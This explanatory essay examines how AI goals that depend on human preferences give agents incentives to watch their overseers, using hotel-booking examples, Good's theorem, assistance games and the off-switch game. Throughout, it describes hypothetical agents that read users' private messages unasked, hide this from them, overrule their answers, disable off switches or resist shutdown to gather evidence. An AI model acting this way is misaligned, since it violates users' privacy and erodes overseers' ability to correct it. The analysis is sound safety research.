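# How AI goals that depend on human preferences create incentives to watch overseers

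## Goals that depend on what people want

An AI agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Sometimes the goal depends on what a person wants. Suppose a user tells an assistant to book a hotel room she would like. The assistant does not know what she likes, but it can find out by, for example, asking her or reading her messages, where she may have complained about a noisy street or a large bill. Either method can lead to a better booking. Reading her messages takes none of her time and may reveal preferences she would never have thought to mention, but it may also reveal things she would rather have kept private.

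If an agent's success depends on what somebody wants, facts about that person are useful to it, so the agent has a reason to collect them even if no company wants the data. Assistants that arrange travel and restaurant tables already draw on stored memories of the user and on connected applications, according to *InferPriv* (2026), a study of privacy leaks in such assistants.

An *overseer* is a person who can instruct, correct, evaluate or stop an AI agent. Overseers include the hotel guest, the developer who trained the assistant and the evaluator who tested it. A *preference-sensitive objective* is a goal whose degree of success depends on human attitudes, such as preferences, approval or instructions. An *incentive* is a feature of the goal and situation that makes some behaviour raise the agent's expected score, whether or not the agent acts on it. *Surveillance* is gathering information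 about an overseer that the overseer has not offered or agreed to give. Reading the guest's messages to her sister without her agreement is surveillance, but asking her about her preferences or reading a folder of past bookings that she opened for that purpose is not.

### Why build an agent this way

The obvious alternative is for people to specify an objective and have the machine find the actions that best achieve it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "standard model" of AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He thinks it fails outside the laboratory because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. For example, the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh told Quanta Magazine that people say they want a self-driving car to avoid collisions. But very cautious cars go too slowly and brake so often that their passengers feel sick, and Sadigh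 has sat in San Francisco traffic behind one that had stopped for something like a plastic bag. Engineers can add rules about comfort and plastic bags, but the list always ends up incomplete. Mistakes in the objective also become more dangerous as machines become more capable, because a capable machine with a fixed objective has reason to resist interference, including from people who have noticed the mistake.

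Russell's replacement, set out in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, rests on three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the book, explains that Russell uses "preference" as an economist would, for whatever a person would rather choose from a set of options. This includes preferring a window seat to an aisle seat and preferring one whole future life to another.

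Most of the safety comes from the second principle. A machine that is certain of its objective has no use for a person shouting "stop". An uncertain one can treat the shout as evidence that it has got something wrong. (The formal version of this idea is the assistance game, in which human and machine share a goal that only the human knows at the start.)

Russell points out that uncertainty about the objective matters only if the machine can learn more about it. Otherwise, the machine could average over the possible objectives and pursue the average as a fixed goal. The new model therefore differs in that preference information flows from people to the machine while it runs. This has large consequences for privacy, because an agent that defers to people because they may know something it does not also has a reason to find out what they know. All the evidence could come through channels that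 people open deliberately, but nothing in the three principles requires that.

In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Russell said a machine could form a general picture of human preferences from books, including novels, and then refine it for one individual. It might learn that the person is a vegan who voted for Donald Trump, try to reconcile the two, and gradually build a more specific model. A person's diet is fairly harmless information, but many people are careful about whom they tell how they voted.

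Asked whether such machines would erode human autonomy, Russell answered that people value their autonomy, so a properly designed machine would preserve it. The same reasoning applies to privacy, since not wanting one's messages read is also a preference that the machine should count. This reply is good but incomplete, because the machine starts out uncertain about that preference too. If it reads a person's messages to find out whether she minds, it has already done what she may object to.

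In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard argued that AI systems should learn human values statistically because people cannot adequately describe their values by any set of rules. In the preface, he called the resulting design "collectivist and intrusive" and admitted that it conflicted with his own somewhat libertarian instincts. He accepted the intrusion because the libertarian alternative, many competing AI systems, seemed more dangerous to him.

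The same book describes an imaginary corporation, Omniscience, whose electronic companions talk to everyone and feed a central server that models who influences whom. Its chief executive tells the server to maximise profits. That system would study people closely without aiming at anything they want, so preference-sensitive objectives are not the only ones that create an incentive to watch people. Almost any ambitious goal that must be achieved through other people creates one. Preference-sensitive objectives are distinctive because facts about the person help determine how well the agent has done on any task, however dull.

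### Preferences, approval and instructions

"What people want" can mean their lasting preferences (which they may never have mentioned), their approval or disapproval of particular pieces of work, or their current instructions. These can conflict. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a study of personal agents and their users' economic interests, gives an example in which an agent deduces that its user has a high income and suggests an expensive option, although the user explicitly asked for the cheapest. The agent ignores the instruction, even though it may have modelled the user very accurately.

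The three attitudes make different facts useful to an agent. An agent scored on lasting preferences gains from knowing anything that is relevant to what the person would choose, including facts about health, money and relationships that the person has never mentioned. An agent scored on expressed approval gains from knowing what its overseer notices, rewards and fails to check. An agent scored on following current instructions gains from knowing what the speaker meant and whether a new instruction is coming.

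Even the third agent, which seems to have the least reason to pry, can have some reason to do so, because instructions often refer to the other attitudes. "Book something I'd like" specifies only a preference, so an agent that takes it literally is back in the first case. Some designers would also have agents infer more about the person. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of assistants that act on their own initiative, keeps Russell's idea that behaviour is evidence of values, and adds the person's condition and understanding of the situation to what the agent should estimate.

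### How the learning works

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and a textbook rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Quanta Magazine describes Russell's example of a robot, Robbie, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for a human, Harriet. Robbie thinks the room could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with an average of +10. Doing nothing is worth 0. If those are the only two options, Robbie books the room because it has the higher expected utility.

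To see what evidence does, simplify the case so that only the extremes are possible and both are equally likely: either Harriet loves comfort (+60) or she hates spending (−40). The average is still +10. Now Robbie comes across a message in which Harriet grumbles about last year's hotel bill. Suppose a thrifty Harriet is four times as likely to write such a message as a comfort-loving one. Bayesian updating is the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence: multiply the old odds by how much better one hypothesis predicts the evidence than the other. Even odds become four to one, so Robbie now puts the chance of thrift at 80%. The expected utility of booking is

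$$0.8 \times (-40) + 0.2 \times 60 = -20$$

and Robbie leaves the room alone.

The sum is the same whether Harriet sent the complaint to Robbie or Robbie found it in a note to her sister, as long as the complaint is equally informative in both cases. How Robbie got it affects the sum only if the utilities include a value for her privacy.

Few systems in use do this arithmetic explicitly. The more common method is training from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs and mark the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the system towards outputs that the second model scores highly. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, the roboticist Anca Dragan describes how researchers used to pretend they could write down a perfect reward function, then turned to learning it from people. *Observation Interference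 in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) notes that this kind of training can be seen as an algorithm for solving assistance games. However, it directly measures approval, and captures lasting preferences only as far as the raters' choices express them. A system trained this way may or may not end up with approval as its own goal, or with any stable goal at all.

### Why watching can be wrong when it helps

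Privacy differs from secrecy. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum judges both the gathering and the spreading of information by whether they suit the setting and follow its norms. Nissenbaum, of Cornell Tech, later listed the parts of such a norm in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019): who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what type it is, and on what terms it passes. A tenant who shows a landlord proof of income loses no privacy, because that is a normal part of renting. But someone who passes on the details of a friend's troubled marriage breaks a norm, even if the friend shared them freely. When Robbie reads the note to the sister, the recipient and the terms change, although the information and the person it concerns stay the same.

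Nissenbaum also denies that notice and a consent box are enough to make a use of someone's information appropriate. A user might give an assistant access to her email so that it can schedule meetings, and be startled when it consults her correspondence about a divorce to choose a hotel. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) describes this as a general risk with agents that work across email, calendars and to-do lists, since they can bring information from one context into another where it does not belong.

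Inference makes things harder. Nissenbaum asks whether the norms for raw data are enough to govern what someone can infer from it, and often they do not seem to be. Harriet may be happy for an assistant to see her restaurant bookings but unhappy that it has worked out from them that she is pregnant. In one InferPriv example, an assistant's reply reveals the user's health condition to a work contact.

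If nothing leaks and the hotel is perfect, has anything gone wrong? The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics* treats surveillance as neutral in itself and says people sometimes welcome it. Supermarket customers accept loyalty cards for the discounts, knowing that the shop will track their purchases. The same entry suggests that people might object strongly if the shop tracked customers without cards by matching their credit-card use to itemised receipts. They would probably still object if the shop sent them equally good offers.

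The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* entry describes Stanley Benn's view that respecting privacy is a way of respecting persons, because someone under observation has to see their own conduct through another's eyes. People also present themselves differently to a neighbour, a student and a spouse. This requires being able to hold some things back from each, and a better hotel room does not restore that ability if observation takes it away.

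An assistant may not be "another" in Benn's sense. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes weak access, where a system acquires information about someone, from strong access, where a subject perceives or understands it. A security camera has only weak access, and on some accounts that does harm only through what people or institutions later do with the footage. Whether an AI agent could have strong access depends on whether understanding is enough or conscious experience is necessary, which the paper leaves open. For now, the firmer objections to unasked reading are that Harriet loses control over who knows what and that a human at the company might see what the agent stored.

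People tend to conform when they know that someone is watching, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and their behaviour is then weaker evidence of their character. An agent trying to learn people's real preferences from their behaviour therefore has some reason to watch them without their noticing.

### Incentives and behaviour

An agent with an incentive to do something would benefit from doing it, but may not do it. A shop assistant alone with an open till has an incentive to take money, but we can't infer from this how many shop assistants steal. An AI agent may leave private messages alone because it has no access to them, because it never works out that reading them would help, or because its training penalised similar behaviour. Russell told 80,000 Hours that the common kinds of reinforcement-learning agent, which learn by trial and error from a reward signal, contain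 no representation of what they are optimising. An incentive can affect such an agent only through training, which makes snooping more likely if the agent tries it and its score rises as a result.

Inferring an incentive from behaviour is just as risky. An assistant that reads an entire mailbox may do so because its maker connected the mailbox by default, or wanted the data for something else. Some of the danger comes from malicious people, and *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) closes by warning that they could use a better understanding of humans to manipulate others or invade their privacy. To attribute the reading to the agent's own goal, one would want to hold the maker's settings fixed and see the agent read more when the information helps with that goal and less when it does not.

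## What a fact about the overseer is worth to the agent

Robbie, the booking robot, changed its mind about the expensive room after it came across Harriet's complaint about a hotel bill. But an agent deciding whether to open a mailbox has to value the messages before it knows what they contain. The *value of information* is how much an agent's expected utility rises if it learns something before it decides.

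In the simple case, Harriet is equally likely to love comfort (+60) or hate spending (−40), so booking without looking at her messages is worth 10. Suppose a thrifty Harriet would have left a complaint in her messages with probability 80%, and a comfort-loving one with probability 20%. Robbie then has an even chance of finding a complaint. If it finds one, it doesn't book the room and scores 0. If it finds none, the chance that she loves comfort rises to 80%, and booking is worth $0.8 \times 60 - 0.2 \times 40 = 40$. Looking first therefore gives Robbie an expected utility of 20, which is 10 more than booking without looking, assuming the search itself doesn't lower utility.

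### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct for the evidence it uses. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces versions of Good's answer back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to Hosiasson, a Polish logician, in 1931.

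Suppose an agent can choose an action $a$ now, or can first make a free observation whose possible results are $E_1, E_2$ and so on. Good's inequality is

$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid E_k] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

The right-hand side is the value of choosing now. The left-hand side is the value of choosing the best action after seeing the result, averaged over the possible results.

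Let $a^*$ be the action the agent would choose without looking. Whatever the result, $a^*$ is still available, so the best action after that result is at least as good as $a^*$. The left-hand side averages the value of the best action over all the results, so it is at least the average value of $a^*$, which is the right-hand side. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the two sides differ only in whether the agent picks the best action before or after averaging over results. An agent that picks separately for each result can't do worse than one that has to make a single pick for all of them. The sides are equal exactly when one action is best whatever the result, so information is worth something only if it might change what the agent does.

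Good also applied the theorem to evidence that a person already has on file. Consulting a record is itself an observation, so it is worth reading the whole record if doing so takes almost no time or effort. Good was thinking of a reasoner's own evidence, but an assistant with standing access to someone else's mailbox is in much the same position.

An observation is free only if making it does not lower the agent's utility, as measured by its own utility function, and leaves the options and the rest of the world as they were. Skyrms illustrates the second condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it. Reading private messages can have a similar effect. If Harriet wants her messages left unread, reading them takes away some of what Robbie is there to provide. A Robbie whose utilities cover only hotels will still treat reading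 them as free.

Skyrms shows that the theorem also holds for inconclusive evidence, such as a half-heard remark, which only shifts an agent's probabilities, as long as the agent trusts the process that shifts them.

### What Harriet's answer is worth

In the original version of the hotel example, the room's value to Harriet is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60, so booking blind is again worth 10. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, then gives Robbie a third option, which is to explain the plan and wait for Harriet to allow it or stop it. There is a 60% chance that she wants the room, and in that case its average value is 30. Otherwise she stops Robbie and the score is 0. Asking is worth

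$$0.6 \times 30 + 0.4 \times 0 = 18$$

so her answer is worth 8 to Robbie. (This gain is also the basis of the off-switch theorem, which gives conditions under which an uncertain machine will let people switch it off.)

Now suppose Robbie could learn the exact number, such as 12 or 57, that the room is worth to her. Robbie would still book whenever the number was positive and stop whenever it was negative, and would still score 18. The extra precision is worth nothing because a yes or no is enough to make this choice. If Harriet answers correctly and asking doesn't lower the score, Robbie has no reason to read her mail as well.

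People do make mistakes, however. Let Harriet give the wrong answer with probability $e$, and let Robbie do as she says. When she is wrong about a room she would like, Robbie scores 0. When she is wrong about a room she would dislike (a 40% chance, with an average value of −20), Robbie books it, which contributes −8. Asking is now worth

$$(1-e) \times 18 + e \times (-8) = 18 - 26e$$

At $e = 0.1$ this is 15.4. A private record that settles the matter would still give Robbie 18, or 2.6 more. Once her error rate reaches about 31%, asking is no better than booking without any information, so the record is worth the full 8.

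This probably overstates the problem, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a human who errs mostly on choices that matter little to her. If Harriet's mistakes follow that pattern and still average 10%, the record's advantage over asking falls from 2.6 to about 0.8.

Records can be misleading too, since Harriet may have written to her sister in a bad mood or as a joke. But a record that is no more reliable than Harriet's answer still has some value. Suppose both are wrong 10% of the time, independently of each other. With both, Robbie can expect 16.3, which is 0.9 more than with her answer alone. When the two agree, Robbie does what they indicate. When they conflict, they cancel out, so Robbie uses the original average of +10 and books the room, even if the "no" came from Harriet and the "yes"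 from her messages. An agent that reads records to supplement people's answers will sometimes overrule those answers, unless its design makes it obey them.

### When questions cost something

Russell considers the case where asking takes up Harriet's valuable time. Suppose asking a question lowers the payoff by 3 and reading her messages doesn't lower it. Even if Harriet never makes a mistake, asking is then worth 15 and reading 18, so Robbie reads. If she is wrong a tenth of the time, asking is worth only 12.4.

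Russell says that if Harriet is grumpy about interruptions, she shouldn't be too surprised if Robbie occasionally does things she doesn't like. That is right if Robbie can only act, stop or ask. But if Robbie can also get into her mailbox, her grumpiness gives it a reason to read her mail instead of asking her. Russell later imagines Robbie learning her preferences "as unobtrusively as possible", which could mean without interrupting her or without her noticing. Reading her messages without telling her would satisfy both meanings.

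Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, analyse agents that lack some detail of a task, such as an unstated preference, and can either ask the person for it or search places such as the person's emails, calendar and notes. In one numerical example, there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer. If they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. Each search carries a penalty of 0.1. If the penalty for interrupting the person is 1.5 or less, the best policy is to ask at once. If it is 3, the agent should ask only after one failed search, rising to three failed searches at 8 and six at 60.

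Even after asking the person a question, the agent in this example should keep searching while the person is busy, until five searches have failed, although the fifth has only about a 4% chance of success. The cost of a search covers computing and tool use but not the person's loss of privacy. However, Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with other useful work to do can be better off asking sooner, because it can do that work while it waits, whereas searching would take up the same time.

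Some experimental agents already make this kind of calculation. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), language models estimated how much each possible question would improve the final choice, subtracted a penalty for the user's time and effort, and asked only if the result was positive. Across four kinds of task, this did as well as or better than the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. In one task, the agent saw five of a user's past flight choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. It was penalized for asking questions but not for using the past choices. The experimenters supplied those choices, so the agent did no snooping, but an agent that weighs information this way in someone's home has a reason to exhaust the unpenalized sources before it asks anything.

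### What makes the incentive grow or stop

When Robbie's only choice was whether to book one room, it gained nothing from knowing Harriet's tastes precisely. Precision helps if Robbie can instead book a plain room that she would certainly value at 20. If Robbie asks whether she would like the expensive room, it books that room if she says yes and the plain one if she says no, and can expect $0.6 \times 30 + 0.4 \times 20 = 26$. If it knows her exact valuation, it books the expensive room only when she values it above 20. The chance of this is 40%, and her average valuation in those cases is 40, so Robbie can expect $0.4 \times 40 + 0.6 \times 20 = 28$.

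The extra detail is now worth 2. Robbie could get the same 2 by asking her which room she prefers, but only once it knows the options. Detailed knowledge of her tastes is also useful for choices nobody has thought of yet. If it is worth 2 on each of fifty bookings, it is worth 100 altogether. A Robbie that also chooses her restaurants, presents and doctors has even more use for it. A general personal assistant therefore has a much stronger incentive to study its user than a program that books one room and shuts down.

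Higher stakes also make a fact about the overseer worth more to the agent. Dong and colleagues' agents scored 1 point for correctly guessing an animal and 10 for correctly diagnosing an illness, so the same improvement in accuracy was worth ten times as much in the medical task. A health assistant therefore has more to gain from a private fact than a game-playing agent does.

A fact about the overseer is worth less when the agent is already fairly sure what she would choose. Suppose Robbie thinks the room is worth somewhere between −10 and +90 to Harriet. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5, so even a perfect answer adds only 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the gain from consulting a rational human when the robot's belief follows a bell curve. The gain grows as the curve widens and shrinks as its average moves away from zero in either direction.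 An agent that knows somebody well therefore has less to gain from another fact about a familiar kind of choice, though a new kind of choice can increase the value of learning more.

An agent has no incentive to learn a fact that wouldn't change its decision. If every hotel in town is full except one, and Harriet has to stay somewhere, Robbie gains nothing by learning what she thinks of its curtains. An agent may also have no need to know a preference in advance if mistakes are easy to correct. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares asking first with acting and letting the user fix the result. If the hotel offers free cancellation, Robbie can book, and Harriet can cancel if she dislikes the room. Provided that cancelling is no trouble to her, the expected result is 18, without Robbie asking or reading anything. Some of the pressure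 to pry therefore comes from actions that people can't easily undo.

### An agent with a fixed goal

Suppose Robbie's instruction is instead to book the cheapest room within a mile of the station. Harriet's taste in hotels now doesn't affect how well Robbie does. Facts about her matter only if she can help or hinder the booking. Robbie might benefit from knowing the limit on her credit card, or whether she is likely to cancel when she sees the photographs. If she is on a long flight and can't help or hinder, these facts are useless too.

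The flight changes much less for the Robbie that cares what she wants. Robbie can't get her answer for a few hours, but a record of her preferences is still worth 8. The record would be worth something even if she were dead and Robbie were settling her estate as she would have wished. A preference-sensitive agent values facts about its overseers even when the overseers are powerless.

In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give a general way to check such claims. They draw a causal influence diagram, a graph of decisions, chance events and utilities, and look for paths along which information can flow. For example, Mr Jones is deciding whether to water his lawn. The weather forecast can be valuable to him because it carries information about the weather, which affects the grass he cares about. He learns nothing further about the grass from whether his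 newspaper arrived, so that fact has no value for this decision. A fact can have value for a single decision only if an information-carrying path links it to the agent's utility, given what the agent already observes.

When Robbie's goal is to get the cheapest room, Harriet's tastes can affect how well Robbie does only through her actions, so they have no effect if she can't act. Her tastes also have a direct effect if Robbie's goal is to serve her preferences, and that effect remains even when she has no power.

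A fixed-goal agent whose overseers can stop it may also have a great deal to gain from learning when they look and what they would object to, and it may use that knowledge to evade them. So it isn't necessarily safer than a preference-sensitive agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot certain of its goal has an incentive to disable its off switch unless the human is perfectly rational. A preference-sensitive agent can have some of the same reasons to watch people, since they can help or hinder it too.

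The sums for both versions of Robbie also leave out how people react. Everitt and colleagues note that extra information can lower an agent's expected utility when others adapt to the agent having it. If Harriet finds out that Robbie reads her messages, she may write them more guardedly or cut off its access. An agent that foresees this has a reason not to read the messages, but also a reason to keep her from finding out.

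### Agents that would rather not know

Good's theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs correctly. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that real AI agents may meet neither condition, in which case they may not value learning. Neth also grants that nothing in the transformer, the design behind most language models, obviously corresponds to a decision rule of this kind. Neth's target is the claim that uncertain machines will always defer to people, which a single counterexample can refute. The worry about surveillance is harder to refute, because it requires only that learning about people is useful to the agent in many ordinary situations.

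Some agents might give extra weight to bad outcomes, which risk-weighted expected utility theory allows. The theory starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might use the square of the probability, so that a 50% chance counts as 25%. *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* describes situations where, for such agents, the risk of misleading evidence outweighs the gains from good evidence.

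Suppose Harriet values the room at +60 with probability 40% and at −40 with probability 60%. A search of her messages has a 20% chance of turning up a hint that she likes luxury. With the hint, the chance that she wants the room rises to 80%, and without it the chance falls to 30%. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser gains 8 from the search. The cautious Robbie looks ahead and sees a 4% chance of finding a false hint and scoring −40, an 80% chance of scoring 0, and a 16% chance of scoring +60. It values the search at

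$$-40 + 0.96^2 \times 40 + 0.16^2 \times 60 = -1.6$$

Doing nothing is worth 0, so Robbie prefers not to look. It also can't look and then be careful, because the same rule would make it book the room once it had the hint.

This does little for Harriet's privacy. The cautious Robbie would also turn down an equally unreliable answer from Harriet herself. And a record that settled the matter would still be worth $0.4^2 \times 60 = 9.6$ to it, because conclusive evidence can't lead it into a bad booking. Such evidence may well be more intrusive to collect than the weak hints this Robbie avoids.

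Other agents might have imprecise credences, holding a range of probabilities where they lack the evidence for a single number. Suppose the chance that Harriet wants the room is exactly 50%, so booking is worth 10, but Robbie has no idea what her sister would think of it, and the sisters' tastes are unrelated. Robbie then learns only that the sisters agree about this hotel. The chance that Harriet wants the room is now the same as the chance that her sister does, which could be anything. If Robbie judges actions by their worst case, it gives up on the room and scores 0. Learning that the sisters disagree would have the same effect. Robbie can foresee this, so it prefers not to learn whether they agree. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing theories of how they should choose.

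Of Neth's doubts about learning, this one seems the most likely to favour asking Harriet directly over reading a mailbox. The mailbox is full of partial clues about people Robbie knows nothing about, whereas Harriet's answer concerns her own taste. Asking loses this advantage if Robbie has no idea how frank she is.

Finally, an agent might doubt its own ability to learn. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner would do better to skip the experiment. Neth gives more mundane reasons for doubt: exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and any physical system can malfunction. Neth adds that if an agent has even a tiny chance of updating wrongly, there is some situation in which it does best to refuse free information.

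Self-doubt removes weak incentives to read much more easily than strong ones. In the earlier example, the hotel is worth between −40 and +60. If Robbie does the reverse of what a conclusive record indicates with probability $f$, the expected value of reading the record is $18 - 26f$, the same formula as for Harriet's mistakes. Reading beats booking blind until $f$ reaches about 31%. If the room is worth between −10 and +90, reading adds only 0.5 even when Robbie makes no mistakes, and an $f$ of just over 1% is enough to remove the incentive. Self-doubt is also no more a reason to leave the mailbox closed than to avoid asking Harriet.

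### When people send misleading signals

Neth's other objection is consistent with Good's theorem. Suppose the room is worth between −10 and +90, and Harriet's answer is misleading with some small probability. If that probability is above about 1.2%, Robbie does better to book without asking than to ask and obey. At 2%, asking and obeying is worth slightly less than the 40 that Robbie gets from booking outright. Asking while remaining free to ignore her answer is worth exactly 40, because Robbie will book regardless of what she says. Hearing her answer does no harm, as the theorem requires, but Robbie no longer defers to her.

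This objection weakens the case for deference but strengthens the case for surveillance. At a 2% error rate, Harriet's answer is worth nothing to Robbie, but a record that settled the matter would still be worth 0.5. In the more uncertain version, with a 10% error rate, a record was worth 2.6 more than her answer. Neth mentions several ways a signal might mislead. The machine may mishear, which a better microphone would fix. But people also lie about what they want, deceive themselves, and answer strategically. In these cases, an agent trying to learn the truth has a reason to look at what they do or write when they aren't addressing it.

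If Robbie were built never to suspect a misleading answer, it would see no advantage in a private record over a question it could ask without any drawback. Neth doubts this would work, because an agent that can't imagine people misrepresenting their preferences would do badly at many real tasks, and at games such as Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and betray one another. Few people would want to deploy such an agent for anything important.

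## Assistance games: learning a goal that only the human knows

So far, Robbie has made decisions while Harriet has been mostly passive. In practice, she also acts, and she can choose her actions with Robbie in mind. An assistance game models both of their choices together, with a shared goal that only Harriet knows at the start.

### The game and how learning arises in it

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game as

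$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^H, \mathcal{A}^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states the world can be in, such as which rooms are free and how much money is left.
- $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^R$ are the actions open to the human and the robot. Harriet can reply, complain or make a booking herself. Robbie can book, ask or wait.
- $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
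- $\Theta$ is the set of preferences Harriet might have, and $\theta$ is the one she does have.
- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward, which is the same for both players.
- $P_0$ is the prior: the probability of each starting state and each $\theta$. Both players know it.
- $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

Only Harriet knows $\theta$ from the start. At each step, she and Robbie both see the state, choose an action, receive the same reward and see what the other did.

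Assistance games grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers someone's goal from their behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that adopted the goal it inferred from a coffee drinker would want coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's goal is always to serve the human, and learning about her helps it do so.

Robbie learns by Bayesian updating. If $\pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ is the chance that a person with preferences $\theta$ would take the action Robbie has just seen, its new belief is

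$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$$

The best joint strategy depends only on this belief and the current state. Robbie could therefore delete its recordings of Harriet and keep its conclusions without doing its job any worse. Deleting the recordings would prevent them from leaking later, but it wouldn't help Harriet if she wanted to keep the conclusions themselves private.

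One of the paper's examples shows how much Robbie gains by watching Harriet. She needs paperclips, each worth $\theta$ to her, and staples, each worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She makes two items, and then Robbie makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If Robbie hasn't watched her, it does best to make 50 of each, which are worth 50. Now suppose she makes two staples if $\theta$ is below a third, two paperclips if it is above two thirds, and one of each in between. If Robbie sees her make two staples, its average estimate of $\theta$ falls to 1/6, so it makes 90 staples, worth $90 \times 5/6 = 75$. Averaged over everything she might do, Robbie's output is worth about 66.7, compared with 50 if it doesn't watch.

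Nobody told Robbie, the robot, to find out what Harriet, the human, likes, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that the shared reward alone gives the robot a reason to learn and the human a reason to teach. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) describes trained agents that behaved this way. One agent, the principal, knew which kind of object earned points, but the other, its assistant, did not. In one experiment, each agent could see only a one-cell window and the objects lay around the edge of the grid, so the assistant had to travel with the principal and observe it. Both agents gained a point for each right object and lost one for each wrong object. The assistant contributed 1.9 of the pair's average score of 4.7.

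Harriet's reason to teach matters for privacy because, if she teaches well, Robbie has almost nothing to gain from her private papers. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. If she ignored Robbie, she would make two staples, and Robbie would follow with 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own two items, but Robbie makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Under this strategy, Robbie's output is worth 67.8 on average, which to one decimal place is what it could achieve if it knew $\theta$ exactly.

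### The off-switch theorem

The off-switch game is a small assistance game about one proposed action, worth $U$ to the human. The robot can act, switch itself off (worth 0), or wait and let her decide. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that she lets the action go ahead. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

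In the paper on this game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, meaning that she allows the action when it is good for her and stops it when it is bad, then

$$\Delta = \min\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\} \ge 0$$

The gain is strictly positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. In the hotel example, the two terms are $30 \times 0.6 = 18$ and $20 \times 0.4 = 8$. The smaller, 8, is the value of Harriet's answer.

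The theorem depends on her choice carrying information about $U$. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth half of $\mathbb{E}[U]$, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has good information about what it should do and the toddler has little, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

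In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study machines that learn from people's stated preferences. They prove that if the human makes mistakes, the machine will stay under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants. A model that outputs a single best guess, as a standard neural network does, does not meet this condition.

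### When watching replaces deferring

A robot that defers because the human knows something it doesn't has less reason to defer once it learns that thing. Even if Harriet gives the wrong answer a tenth of the time, asking and obeying her is worth 5.4 more to Robbie than booking without asking. Once Robbie has read a record that settles what she prefers, obeying her is worth 2.6 less than acting on the record. Robbie's only goal is still to do what is good for Harriet, but it will overrule her whenever she gets her own preferences wrong.

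Privacy therefore also helps an overseer keep some control over the machine, because a machine that cannot fully read her can still learn something from her decisions.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turns this into an objection to using uncertainty as a safety measure. An AI might think its true goal is one of three. It starts to pursue one of them, sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button, and concludes that this goal was wrong, which leaves two. A half-and-half compromise between those two might score 50 whichever is right, while people working without the AI would score 70 and an AI that knew the right goal would score 100. Shutting down therefore beats the compromise. But the AI could do better still by avoiding shutdown, gathering evidence until it knows which goal is right, and then pursuing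 that goal for a score of nearly 100. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown now.

Arbital argues that designers can't stop this by making the AI believe that it can't learn the answer from observation. The AI defers only because it thinks that what people do is linked to its true goal. If that link exists, the AI can learn about the goal by watching them. Convincing the AI that there is no link would remove its reason to defer.

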